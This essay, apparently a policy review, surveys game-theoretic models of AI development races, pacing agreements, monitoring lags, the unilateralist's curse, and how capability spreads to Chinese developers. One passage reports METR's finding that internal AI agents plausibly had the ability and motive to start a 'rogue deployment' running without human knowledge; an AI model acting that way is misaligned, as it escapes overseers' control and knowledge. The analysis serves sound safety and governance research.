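Starting early may have some advantage, however. When Abou Chakra and Traulsen let the common fund earn interest, players gave mostly in the first half instead of the second. Safety research could work the same way if early findings make later research more productive.

The experiments on unknown thresholds resemble AI development more closely, because nobody knows how much safety work is enough or which capability is the first dangerous one. Their results are less encouraging. If METR is right that Anthropic's July models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, even a company that writes down its own danger point may be unable to tell when it has reached it.

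AI developers face both a prize for coming out ahead and a shared danger. The collective-risk games have only the shared danger. Fernández Domingos and Han's race has a prize, but a player's recklessness endangers only that player's winnings. To see how the prize and the danger might interact, suppose the Brussels game gave a prize of 60 units to whoever kept the most. Players who tied would split the prize, and in a disaster it would be lost along with everything else.

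If the target is known to be 120 and everyone gives 20, each player can expect 30 units, from the 20 they keep and a sixth of the prize. A player who gives 18 instead would win the prize but make the group miss the target, and could expect only about 8 units, so nobody has a reason to give less.

If the target could instead be anywhere from 108 to 132 and everyone gives 22 to be safe, each player's expected payoff is 28. A player who cuts their contribution to 20 takes the whole prize, and the group has only a 1 in 12 chance of missing the target, so that player's expected payoff rises to 74. In this example, the prize undermines cooperation only when the danger point is uncertain.

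## What must rivals see of each other to keep a safe pace?

A threat to speed up if a rival does will deter the rival only if the rival expects others to notice. Companies show the public their products, but their most capable models may be in use only internally. Researchers who have modelled the problem seem to disagree about whether seeing more would help. In some analyses, hidden progress ruins cooperation, while in others, everyone would be safer knowing less about each other.

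### How two firms could pace each other

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* appeared twelve days after the largest American laboratories endorsed a slowdown in September 2026. In it, the economists Fudenberg and Koh ask when two profit-seeking firms would hold back without a government forcing them to.

Each firm chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Its capability is the sum of its past speeds, and the frontier is the capability of whichever firm is ahead. The *safety threshold* is the highest capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle. It advances at a fixed speed g, less than 1. In this model, pacing means keeping the frontier exactly on the threshold by developing at speed g.

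There is no danger at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can happen at any time, and its hazard rate stays the same or rises as the frontier gets further ahead of safety research. Pausing doesn't remove the danger immediately, because models above the threshold remain dangerous until safety research catches up.

A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, so its profit at any moment is exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability). Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

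The hazard changes during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it in one number, the *effective hazard*. This is the constant hazard rate that would make a race starting at the threshold worth as much to the firms as it is under the changing hazard.

The incentives depend on how the effective hazard compares with the profit growth that a firm gives up by slowing down. Suppose both firms slow from full speed to g. Each loses growth of (1 − g)α from its own capability but regains (1 − g)β because its rival is slower too, so the net cost is (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that slows alone gets nothing back and loses the full (1 − g)α. These two costs are the boundaries between three regimes:

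- **Below (1 − g)(α − β)**, only racing is stable. The danger is too small to justify slowing down even if both firms do it.
- **Between the two values**, racing and pacing are both equilibria. The firms prefer to pace together, but each will race if it expects the other to race whatever happens.
- **Above (1 − g)α**, pacing is an equilibrium and racing in every situation isn't. A firm that is ahead would rather slow down for a while even if its rival never did.

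Greater danger therefore makes pacing easier to sustain. Faster safety research also helps, because a firm that keeps to the threshold then gives up less growth. Patience helps too, since the worst dangers of a race come later. But if the hazard rises steadily with distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI can. The firms in the model count only their own lost profits, and they would pace more readily if they also cared about everyone else a disaster would harm.

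### Slowing alone and slowing together

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle regime with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, which puts the lower boundary at 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5 and the upper boundary at 0.5 × 2 = 1. They set the effective hazard at 0.9 and the discount rate at 3. Both are rates per unit of the model's time, which doesn't correspond to any number of months or years.

For two firms that are level on the threshold, pacing forever is worth 1/(3 − 0.5), or 0.4, per unit of their current profit. Racing forever is worth 1/(3 + 0.9 − 1), or 0.3448, so both firms would rather pace.

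Suppose one firm is on the threshold with a capability of 0.2 and its rival is at 0.1. If the leader slows to half speed while the rival goes at full speed, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. Until then, the leader's profit stays level because its own progress raises profit as fast as the rival's progress lowers it. With discounting, the leader's profit over this period is worth 0.1504, and whatever comes afterwards is discounted to 0.5488 of its value.

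| Leader's choice | Rival's choice | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Race throughout | Race throughout | 0.3448 |
| Slow down until the rival catches up, then race | Race throughout | 0.1504 + 0.5488 × 0.3448 = 0.3396 |
| Slow down until the rival catches up, then pace | Race to catch up, then pace | 0.1504 + 0.5488 × 0.4 = 0.3699 |

Slowing down leaves the leader about 1.5% worse off if the rival always races, and about 7% better off if the rival will also slow down after catching up. Both kinds of rival behave the same way during the leader's slowdown, so the leader has to decide before it can observe which kind it faces.

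The last row also shows that the leader loses its lead by pacing. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the firm behind doesn't slow down until it has caught up. If the hazard is a constant 0.9 above the threshold, the same formulas imply that the leader will accept this only if its lead is smaller than about 0.29, the point at which it earns about 2.4 times as much as its rival. With a bigger lead, it would rather race forever. This is awkward for anyone who, like Amodei, wants to pace the frontier and also stay ahead of China. But both firms have the same top speed in the model, whereas the export controls he supports are meant to lower China's.

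Pacing must also begin before capability gets too far above the threshold. Otherwise, two firms would have to pause for a long time while safety caught up, and they would prefer to keep racing and accept the danger.

### What hidden models do to an agreement

In the example, each firm always knows the other's capability. Fudenberg and Koh then add a lag, L, between developing a model and deploying it. Until deployment, rivals can't see the new capability, and it neither earns money nor creates danger.

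A firm that breaks a pacing agreement can therefore race for a time L before its rival finds out and starts racing too. Both firms now move at full speed, so the cheat keeps a lead of (1 − g)L until disaster strikes. A longer delay in detection gives the cheat a bigger lead, which makes cheating more tempting.

When the effective hazard is below the lower boundary, firms won't pace, however short the lag before they see each other's progress. When it is at or above the upper boundary, pacing can survive any lag. In the middle range, provided the hazard never rises above the upper boundary, pacing survives only up to a maximum lag. Fudenberg and Koh give an equation for that maximum. The table shows the solutions for a constant hazard above the threshold, using the other numbers from their example.

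| Hazard rate above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing can hold |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

When the hazard falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the longest tolerable lag falls to about a seventh of what it was. Firms that see a moderate danger therefore need to learn about each other's progress much sooner than firms that see a severe one.

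That makes disagreement about the hazard a problem too. With a lag of 0.3, a company that puts the hazard at 0.8 would keep to the agreement, but one that puts it at 0.6 would secretly race. Outside inspections would have to be fast enough to deter the least worried company.

Greater visibility makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it. Racing remains an equilibrium throughout the middle range, even with no lag. With a lag, two firms that start even can get stuck racing at any level of hazard, because neither can lower the frontier by slowing down on its own.

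Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, perhaps through an evaluator who works inside the company. METR, an outside evaluator, has already assessed the risks from AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its evaluators had access to the most capable internal models at all four companies and to private information about how the companies used them, so one organisation saw what these rivals hide from one another.

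The exercise still fell far short of what a pacing agreement would need. No Chinese company took part, and METR was looking for signs that AI agents might escape control, not measuring whether each company was keeping to an agreed speed. The exercise covered the four weeks to 16 March, and METR published the results on 19 May, so a competitor would have learned of a sprint at least two months late.

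METR's findings also cast doubt on Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that an AI model is harmless until its release. METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge. If unreleased models are dangerous, companies have less reason to cheat, because a secret sprint also endangers the company that attempts it. But a company can benefit from cheating long before a model earns any revenue, by using the model to speed up its research. Fudenberg and Koh's analysis leaves out both effects.

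### When more knowledge means more danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the oldest formal model of an AI race, reports the surprising result that the danger tends to increase as teams know more about each other's abilities, and even about their own.

In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

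A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. The number e measures enmity, and when it is 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations. Teams may know nobody's capability, not even their own, which is plausible if they know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is. They may know only their own capability. Or they may know everyone's. For e = 1 and μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

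| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, has little reason to take risks. With only one rival, it already has an even chance of winning, and reducing safety would improve that chance too little to justify the danger. Once teams know their own capability, the weak ones take large risks. In the two-team example, each chooses a safety level equal to half its capability, so a team with a capability of 0.5 runs a 75% risk of disaster if it wins, and one with 1.6 runs a 20% risk.

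If the teams know everything, the risk of disaster depends on the gap between the top two. With enmity at 1, the runner-up takes no precautions, and the leader can take only as many as its lead allows. A lead of 0.3 therefore means a 70% risk of disaster, even if both teams are highly capable.

Knowing every team's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own. If e is 0.5 and μ is 1, the risk with two teams is 42% when they know everyone's capability and 56% when they know only their own. The risk is lowest, at 0%, when they don't know any team's capability, including their own.

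More teams generally mean more danger. When teams know nobody's capability or everybody's, the risk always rises with the number of teams, unless it is already zero. It can fall when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. For e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. Armstrong and colleagues still recommend encouraging teams to merge. Splitting them up would help only in unusual cases, and the new teams would have to forget what they knew about each other's abilities.

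### How luck changes the result

In that model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck. Two states still choose between safety and performance, but the better performer is only more likely to win. How much more likely depends on the race's *decisiveness*, m. A state that is 0.5 ahead in performance wins 73% of the time when m is 2 and 95% of the time when m is 6. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

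Knowing no one's capabilities is still at least as safe as knowing only one's own. But public knowledge of capabilities is now usually safer than private knowledge, and is more dangerous only when the race is very decisive. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge becomes the more dangerous of the two at about m = 6.

Publishing capabilities can make states more careful or less, depending on what they learn. If they learn that they are far apart, the weaker one has little to gain from recklessness and the stronger one can be careful without losing its lead. If they learn that they are close, both cut corners on safety. When luck matters a lot, even close rivals gain little by cutting corners, so publishing mostly does good.

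Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to be less decisive at the start, when nobody knows which approach will work, and more decisive near the end. Their results therefore favour openness early and secrecy later. No one can say when to switch, though, because no one knows when superintelligence will arrive. If governments follow this advice but disagree about the timing, one may still be publishing its capabilities when another has begun to hide its own.

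Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with cases from the Cold War, including a missile race that they argue credible information might have prevented. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. When the United States discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

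What happened next fits their model less well. According to the model, states that know they are far apart should compete less, but by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 of the missiles, although it had known for years that it was ahead. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 fits better. It showed the Americans that a close rival had beaten them, and they sped up their own programme and put a satellite in orbit four months later. Either way, a few cases that researchers chose to illustrate a theory can't test it.

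### The laggard's position

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) models a race between two states. Each has one of three levels of knowledge about a technology, and both states always see both levels. In each period, each state decides whether to wait or deploy. A state that deploys the most powerful version it can build is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both. Deploying a weaker version is safer. Waiting gives a state a chance of moving up a level, and at the top level it can deploy without danger.

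The laggard's strength and hostility determine when the race is most dangerous. If the laggard is too weak to win by gambling, or doesn't much mind losing, it waits until it has caught up, so the danger is greatest when the states are level. But a hostile and fairly capable laggard will gamble straight away. In one of the paper's examples, the danger falls when such a laggard catches up. While it is behind, deploying its best technology carries an 11% chance of disaster at each attempt. After moving up a level, it could deploy something just as powerful with a 1% chance.

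Safety improvements can also make disaster more likely. In an example with fairly low enmity, the laggard holds back as long as deploying its most powerful version carries a risk of more than about 17%. If research brings the risk just below that level, both states deploy their most powerful versions at every stage, and the overall chance of disaster rises. Further improvements then reduce that chance. The draft therefore advises that it may sometimes be better to delay sharing a safety technique until it can reduce the danger substantially.

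### Ability and conduct

These models conflict with Fudenberg and Koh's less than they seem to, because the players observe different things. In the models of Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al., players learn about each other's *ability* and then choose a safety level once, without seeing the other's choice in time to respond. Knowing more can only help them decide how much risk to take. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms watch each other's *conduct* while an agreement is running and can respond to a breach.

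In a small extension of Armstrong and colleagues' model, two teams know that they are equally capable, and enmity is 1. Neither has a lead to give up for safety, so in equilibrium neither takes any precautions. Disaster is then certain, and both get 0.

If the two teams kept a promise of complete safety, each would win half the time, for an expected value of 0.5. If one secretly cut its safety level to 0.99, it would be sure to win, and its expected value would rise to 0.99. But if the other team could see the cut and match it before either built its AI, the cheat would again have an even chance of winning, now with a slightly more dangerous AI. Its expected value would be 0.495, less than if it had kept its promise. So these teams could avoid the certain disaster that came from knowing each other's ability if they could also see each other's conduct in time to respond.

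Armstrong and colleagues warn that when teams need an agreement, secrecy about capabilities can make it harder to build trust. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that information has different effects where agreements are possible, because states can make their behaviour depend on each other's. *The IAEA Solution*, a related model by Stafford and Trager, describes one such agreement that needs no outside enforcer. A laggard promises not to pursue one kind of technology, and in return the leader shares other technical discoveries.

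In Stafford and colleagues' model, rivals observe each other in every period, but they still see only ability. Each side's knowledge grows by chance, at a rate it can't choose, so a rival's progress doesn't reveal whether it has shown restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, capability grows only as fast as a firm chooses, so a jump in capability is evidence of a breach.

In practice, a disclosure that shows whether a company has kept to an agreed limit, such as a published test score, often also shows competitors how close it is to superintelligence. One solution would be for an evaluator to see everything but report only whether the company has kept to the agreed pace. In the middle range, Fudenberg and Koh's firms need to know only that, because their strategy is to keep to the pace until they see another firm depart from it, and then race.

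Such a report would protect more if the agreement limited how fast capability could grow than if it capped capability itself. Under a cap, companies would probably move up to the limit, and everyone could guess that they were equally capable. Either way, each company would have to trust an evaluator whose evidence it couldn't check.

### Waiting for the other side to stop

Even information about conduct can do harm if each side is unsure whether the other would ever stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026), a companion paper, studies two firms that develop at full speed until they decide to stop for good. The danger comes from developing the technology, so once both have stopped, they can keep profiting from what they have built without further risk.

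If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where a firm would stop if it assumed its rival had already stopped. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too, because the rival has no reason to go on alone.

If a firm stops first and its rival takes time to find out, the firm loses ground while the rival keeps racing and the danger continues. In one of the paper's examples, stopping together is worth 10 times a firm's current profit, racing forever is worth about 1.2 times, and stopping alone, with a rival that never finds out, is worth about 0.7 times. When the news takes more than 15 units of time to arrive on average, it is an equilibrium for both firms to race until disaster.

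That bar is very low. The hazard in the example is 1 per unit of time, so with an average delay of 15 units, the rival has only a 1 in 16 chance of finding out that the other has stopped before disaster strikes. Even this small chance makes stopping first as good as racing forever, because stopping together is so valuable. With faster news, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, but each firm would still like the other to stop first. Both therefore go past the safe stopping point, though by less as the news speeds up.

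The result changes when each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops, whatever it sees. Suppose each puts the chance that the other is willing to stop at about 8%. In the same example, three things can happen as detection improves:

| Average delay before a rival's stop becomes visible | Outcome |
|---|---|
| More than about 2.3 units | Stopping together immediately is an equilibrium, and so is racing until disaster |
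| Between about 0.6 and 2.3 units | Every equilibrium ends in disaster |
| Less than about 0.6 units | Stopping first pays, so racing forever is no longer an equilibrium |

The middle row arises because faster news makes waiting for proof less risky. When news is slow, a firm that keeps going until it confirms that its rival has stopped runs a long risk of disaster, so it may as well stop on the agreed date. When news is faster, a firm can risk waiting, but if both firms wait for proof, neither stops. A firm can stop first and count on a willing rival to follow quickly only when news is faster still.

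In this example, the trap exists only if the firms put the chance that a rival is willing to stop between about 7% and 12%. Above 12%, better monitoring secures cooperation without first destroying it. But the range depends heavily on the payoffs. If the firms discounted future profits five times as heavily, the same formulas would put it between about 22% and 36%, which is a believable level of trust between hostile governments.

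Fast monitoring can't make up for a complete lack of trust. In the original example, if each firm thinks there is less than about a 5% chance that its rival would stop, stopping first isn't worthwhile however fast the monitoring is. Very slow monitoring is a problem even when firms trust each other, because a willing rival can't respond to a stop it hasn't seen.

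## What changes when many actors hold the capability?

The pacing agreements in Fudenberg and Koh's models have two parties, but in late 2026 three American companies are at the frontier and many other developers are a few months behind. When that many can act, someone may do something dangerous even if nobody is competing and everyone means well.

### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols. Nineteen decide that this would do more harm than good, but the twentieth disagrees and goes ahead, and the temperature drops by almost one degree. Under this *unilateralist's curse*, the most optimistic country's judgement determines the outcome, however sensible the average judgement is. The problem resembles the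 winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

Suppose ten developers each have a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, and publishing any of the models' weights would do more harm than good. Each developer judges this independently and has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, so there is a 40% chance that someone publishes. In general, if N actors each have an independent chance p of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If each of the ten developers made a new independent judgment every year, the chance that at least one had published would reach 64% after two years and 92% after five.

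In the paper's model, each actor's estimate is the true value of the act plus a random error. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, one actor alone goes ahead 16% of the time. With four actors, the chance that at least one does is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%. Estimates are as likely to be too low as too high, but once an actor with a high estimate goes ahead, those with lower estimates can't undo the act.

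In the model, the act has the same value whoever performs it. This assumption fits publishing weights, since the files are the same wherever they come from. It fits building superintelligence less well, because each developer may believe its own system would be safer than a rival's.

The unilateralist's curse also applies when any one party can block something good, as each permanent member of the UN Security Council can with its veto. If ten governments must all ratify a worthwhile treaty, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the treaty has about a 40% chance of failing.

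### Remedies

The simplest remedy is for the actors to share their information and reasoning before anyone acts. But they may not know who the others are, the information itself may be dangerous, and well-informed people often still disagree.

An actor can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone. Its decision to go ahead matters only if all the others hold back, so it should consider what it could infer from their restraint. If nine equally competent developers have considered publishing and decided against it, the tenth has probably missed something. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much more cautious actors should be in an example where good and bad acts are equally likely. A lone actor should go ahead if its estimate of the act's value is above 0. With two actors the threshold rises to 0.54, and with four it rises to 1, which is as large as the typical error in an estimate.

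*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* takes this reasoning to its conclusion. If everyone who favours the act went ahead, silence from the others would be strong evidence against it, so each actor should stay silent. But if everyone always stayed silent, their silence would reveal nothing, and each actor should trust its own judgement after all. In the equilibrium between these extremes, actors who favour the act go ahead only some of the time. With fifteen actors who are each right 75% of the time, that is about 15% of the time. The post's formulas then give these results:

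| How the fifteen decide | Chance that a harmful act goes ahead | Chance that a good act doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own judgement | 99% | Almost 0% |
| Each allows for the curse, without talking | 43% | 18% |
| Majority vote | 2% | 2% |

Voting works best by a wide margin. Bostrom and colleagues therefore propose that actors defer to a vote or an existing institution when they act, but keep their own views. They point to the American microbiologists who agreed in 1974 to stop research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

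Deciding who should vote is harder. If only those able to perform the act can vote, the vote excludes everyone who thought the act a bad idea and never acquired the ability, as well as the millions of people it would affect. A country that intends to go ahead whatever the result arguably shouldn't vote. National laws don't solve the problem either when the effects are global, because the most permissive country decides for everyone.

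The figures in the table are also correct only if people make their mistakes independently. The mistakes of the ten developers with a 5% chance each could instead have a common cause. For example, one time in ten, a flawed safety test might make the model look harmless, and each developer would then have an even chance of publishing. The rest of the time, nobody would publish. Each developer's chance would still be 5%, but the chance that at least one publishes would fall from 40% to 10%.

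Voting, however, is much less useful in this case. The chance that six or more of the ten favour publishing is about three in a million with independent judgements, but almost 4% with the flawed test. AI developers hire from one another, read the same research and run many of the same tests, so they are less likely to include a lone optimist than ten strangers are. But for the same reason, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. A reader commenting on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* advised people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", so that the group has some independent opinions to combine.

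### When acting alone is right

That essay objects to deference mainly because it would also stop good acts. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going. Most people with access to them presumably thought that leaking them was wrong, so a vote would have stopped him. The essay adds others who acted against the views of those around them, including Harriet Tubman and the physician Ignaz Semmelweis. It argues that loyalty, fear of punishment and habit already hold people back more than enough.

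Bostrom and colleagues discuss Ellsberg and concede that deference might not have improved history. But they say people may remember lone successes better than lone failures, such as a landowner's release of one or two dozen rabbits in Australia in 1859. They also suggest that the curse may have done good in the past by offsetting an excessive respect for authority, which is weaker in science today.

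*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) examines what happens after someone acts. Armstrong argues that a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on even if computer screening predicts side effects, because years of trials will catch a bad drug. Society has few such safeguards against rare disasters, in poorly regulated fields, or for new technologies, and Armstrong thinks future AI falls into all three categories.

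His argument separates the cases better than a general rule for or against conformity. An employee who says publicly that a company has hidden a dangerous test result may be wrong, but others can then check the claim, whereas nobody can take back published model weights. Developers therefore have reason to defer to others before releasing a dangerous model, and much less reason to defer before warning about one.

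### Rivalry and carelessness

The unilateralist's curse can arise simply because developers judge the danger differently, whereas racing requires a conflict of interest and can happen even when everyone agrees about the danger. Sharing information might persuade the one optimist among ten well-meaning developers to hold back, but it won't stop worried developers from hurrying if each wants to win.

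More competitors usually make a race worse, as Armstrong and colleagues found for teams with different abilities. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, reaches a similar conclusion about release dates. Qi considers two firms whose models improve with time, where the first to release takes the larger share of the market. If a model closes the distance to its best possible quality at a continuous rate of 100% a year, firms discount the future at 10% a year, and the first to release takes 70% of the market, Qi's formulas imply that a firm with no competitor would release after 2.4 years, when its model had reached 91% of its potential. Two competing firms would release after less than five months, at 32%. Each additional firm increases the pressure to release early, which puts safety at odds with competition law. But Qi assumes that a more developed model is safer, which is reasonable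 for a chatbot released with too little testing but doubtful for a system whose danger comes from its abilities.

Carelessness is a third problem, and it can cause harm even when developers agree and aren't racing. Suppose nine developers each have a 1% chance a year of an accident that harms everyone, and a tenth has a 20% chance. The total risk is 27% a year. Eliminating the risk from the nine careful developers would lower the total only to 20%, while making the tenth as careful as the others would lower it to below 10%. A safety agreement among the most conscientious companies may therefore achieve little, and the careless companies, whose participation would reduce risk the most, may be the least likely to join. Helping them might work better than excluding them, since a careless developer can often use a safety technique that someone else has paid to develop.

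### Who is near the frontier

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the American frontier as largely a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also build their own models. In China, dozens of companies have the capability, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu. New ones appear with little warning. The food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026, and by the end of the month the model was among the three most used on OpenRouter, an AI model marketplace.

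Gul's count is probably far higher than the number of developers who could soon build a dangerous general system. Some of these companies excel in one area, as ByteDance does in video, and popularity on a marketplace depends on price as well as ability.

Most leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so the lag between open-weight and closed models is a rough guide to how far behind those developers are. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures this lag by finding the first day a public closed model reached the same score as an open-weight one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks models can complete, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compares their hacking and security skills.

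| Measure | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, China) | 93 days |
| General ability, 3 December 2026 | Ergo (Amazon, United States) | 177 days |
| Length of tasks, September 2026 | Open models in general | About 4.4 months |
| Cyber skills | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai, China) | 6 to 7 months |

The lag varies with the release cycle. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and it fell a day further behind each day after that. The lag also varies by skill, and the largest gap in the table is in one of the most dangerous skills. These figures exclude unreleased models, so the leaders' real advantage may be larger.

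### How capability spreads

For anyone who wants the leading AI companies to slow down, China's current lag matters less than how a slowdown would change it. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, split Chinese capability into a part that China produces with its own chips, people and data, and a part that derives from the United States. If the American companies slowed down, growth in the second part would slow too.

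Nobody knows how much of a follower's progress comes from the leader, but a simple example shows how much it matters. Suppose the follower is three months behind, measured at the leader's old speed, and has been moving just as fast. If the leader halves its speed and none of the follower's progress comes from the leader, the follower catches up in six months. If half of it does, that half slows as well, and catching up takes a year. If the leader also manages to cut off everything it was passing on, the follower's speed halves too, and the gap stays at three months.

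Capability spreads fastest when developers publish a model's weights, and anyone who modifies a published model can also remove its safeguards. But people can't learn how to build the next model from the weights alone. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for the training data. It also reports that the US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

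In *distillation*, a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. This requires only the ordinary access that companies sell to the public. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that US federal agencies have accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, though analysts say distillation isn't the only reason Chinese models have been catching up. tilmanr and Schaeffer give distillation priority because it probably contributes a lot to this catching up and is comparatively easy to reduce.

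Published research and employees who change jobs spread the method for building a model, but not the model itself. Secrecy slows this down, but people can often work out what is kept secret. In the 1970s, when only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb worked, staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* pieced together the mechanism and published it. Of these routes, only theft gives others a model before its owner has released it.

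Training and running large models also takes computing power, which a company can rent abroad if it isn't allowed to buy the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses American exports, moved to close this route with a rule in November 2026. According to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026), the rule should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to evade existing restrictions.

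The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the rule. Since 19 November, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips has needed a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

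The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of diversion, with an exception for qualifying American companies. But it formally removes most of a January 2025 rule that the Trump administration had never enforced, including a control on exporting the weights of some AI models.

The limit is low enough to affect the training of any frontier model, which takes many thousands of chips. A Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected data centres, which would be a poor way to train a large model but enough to run many copies of one. The policy also may not last. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell the H200 and similar chips to China itself, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review.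 Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips, so American controls can make catching up harder without preventing it.

### How many must agree?

An agreement has to include everyone who could reach the danger point before it expires. If the leading American companies stopped tomorrow, Raschka's figures suggest that Moonshot could match their public models in about three months, and Amazon in about six. Both might take longer without new American models to learn from, but a one-year American pause would probably still need Chinese participation and the consent of companies that aren't leaders today.

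Coordination is less difficult than the number of companies suggests, as long as almost all of them are under the authority of the US or Chinese government. The two governments could bind dozens of developers if each enforced the agreement at home. They would also have to deal with data centres in other countries and with everyone who had already downloaded a sufficiently capable model.

How fast the number of actors with dangerous AI grows depends on the level of ability that is dangerous. The cost of reaching any fixed level falls as chips and methods improve, so more actors can reach it every year. The cost of staying at the frontier has been rising, which may keep the number of leaders small. If superintelligence requires the world's largest data centres at the time it arrives, an agreement might need only a handful of parties even in 2040. If a much lower level of ability is already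 dangerous, for example in hacking, an agreement would need more parties with each year of delay.

Suppose three developers can reach the danger point today and the number doubles each year. If each has a 5% chance of going ahead against everyone's interests, the chance that at least one does is 14% now, 26% with six developers next year, 46% with twelve the year after, and 71% with twenty-four in three years. If each also has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing to sign, an agreement that needs every signature fails just as often. A later arrival date gives negotiators more time but may also leave them with many more developers to persuade. Since nobody knows the date, there is a case for the few current leaders making an agreement early and letting others join later, as long as it doesn't depend on every newcomer's consent.

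### Few holders or many?

Having fewer developers would ease all three problems. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that it may be better to follow a path on which one actor gains a decisive strategic advantage, which it could use to stabilise the world if necessary. Their concern is that superintelligence might discover a weapon that could destroy humanity and is cheap and easy to build. Everyone would then have to refrain from building it, and ensuring this could require extreme surveillance and restraint.

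Several superintelligences might also fight each other, even if each one did what its developers wanted. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* compares this to the Cuban Missile Crisis, when two governments came close to nuclear war even though both regarded it as a catastrophe. Separately trained systems could have different ideas of a fair division, or one could mistake the other's threat for a bluff. Greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because there can be several reasonable divisions, with each side preferring a different one. Developers could reduce the risk by making their systems compatible or building a single one together. The article argues that they are better placed to agree on this now than their AI systems would be later, because they don't yet know which arrangement would favour whom.

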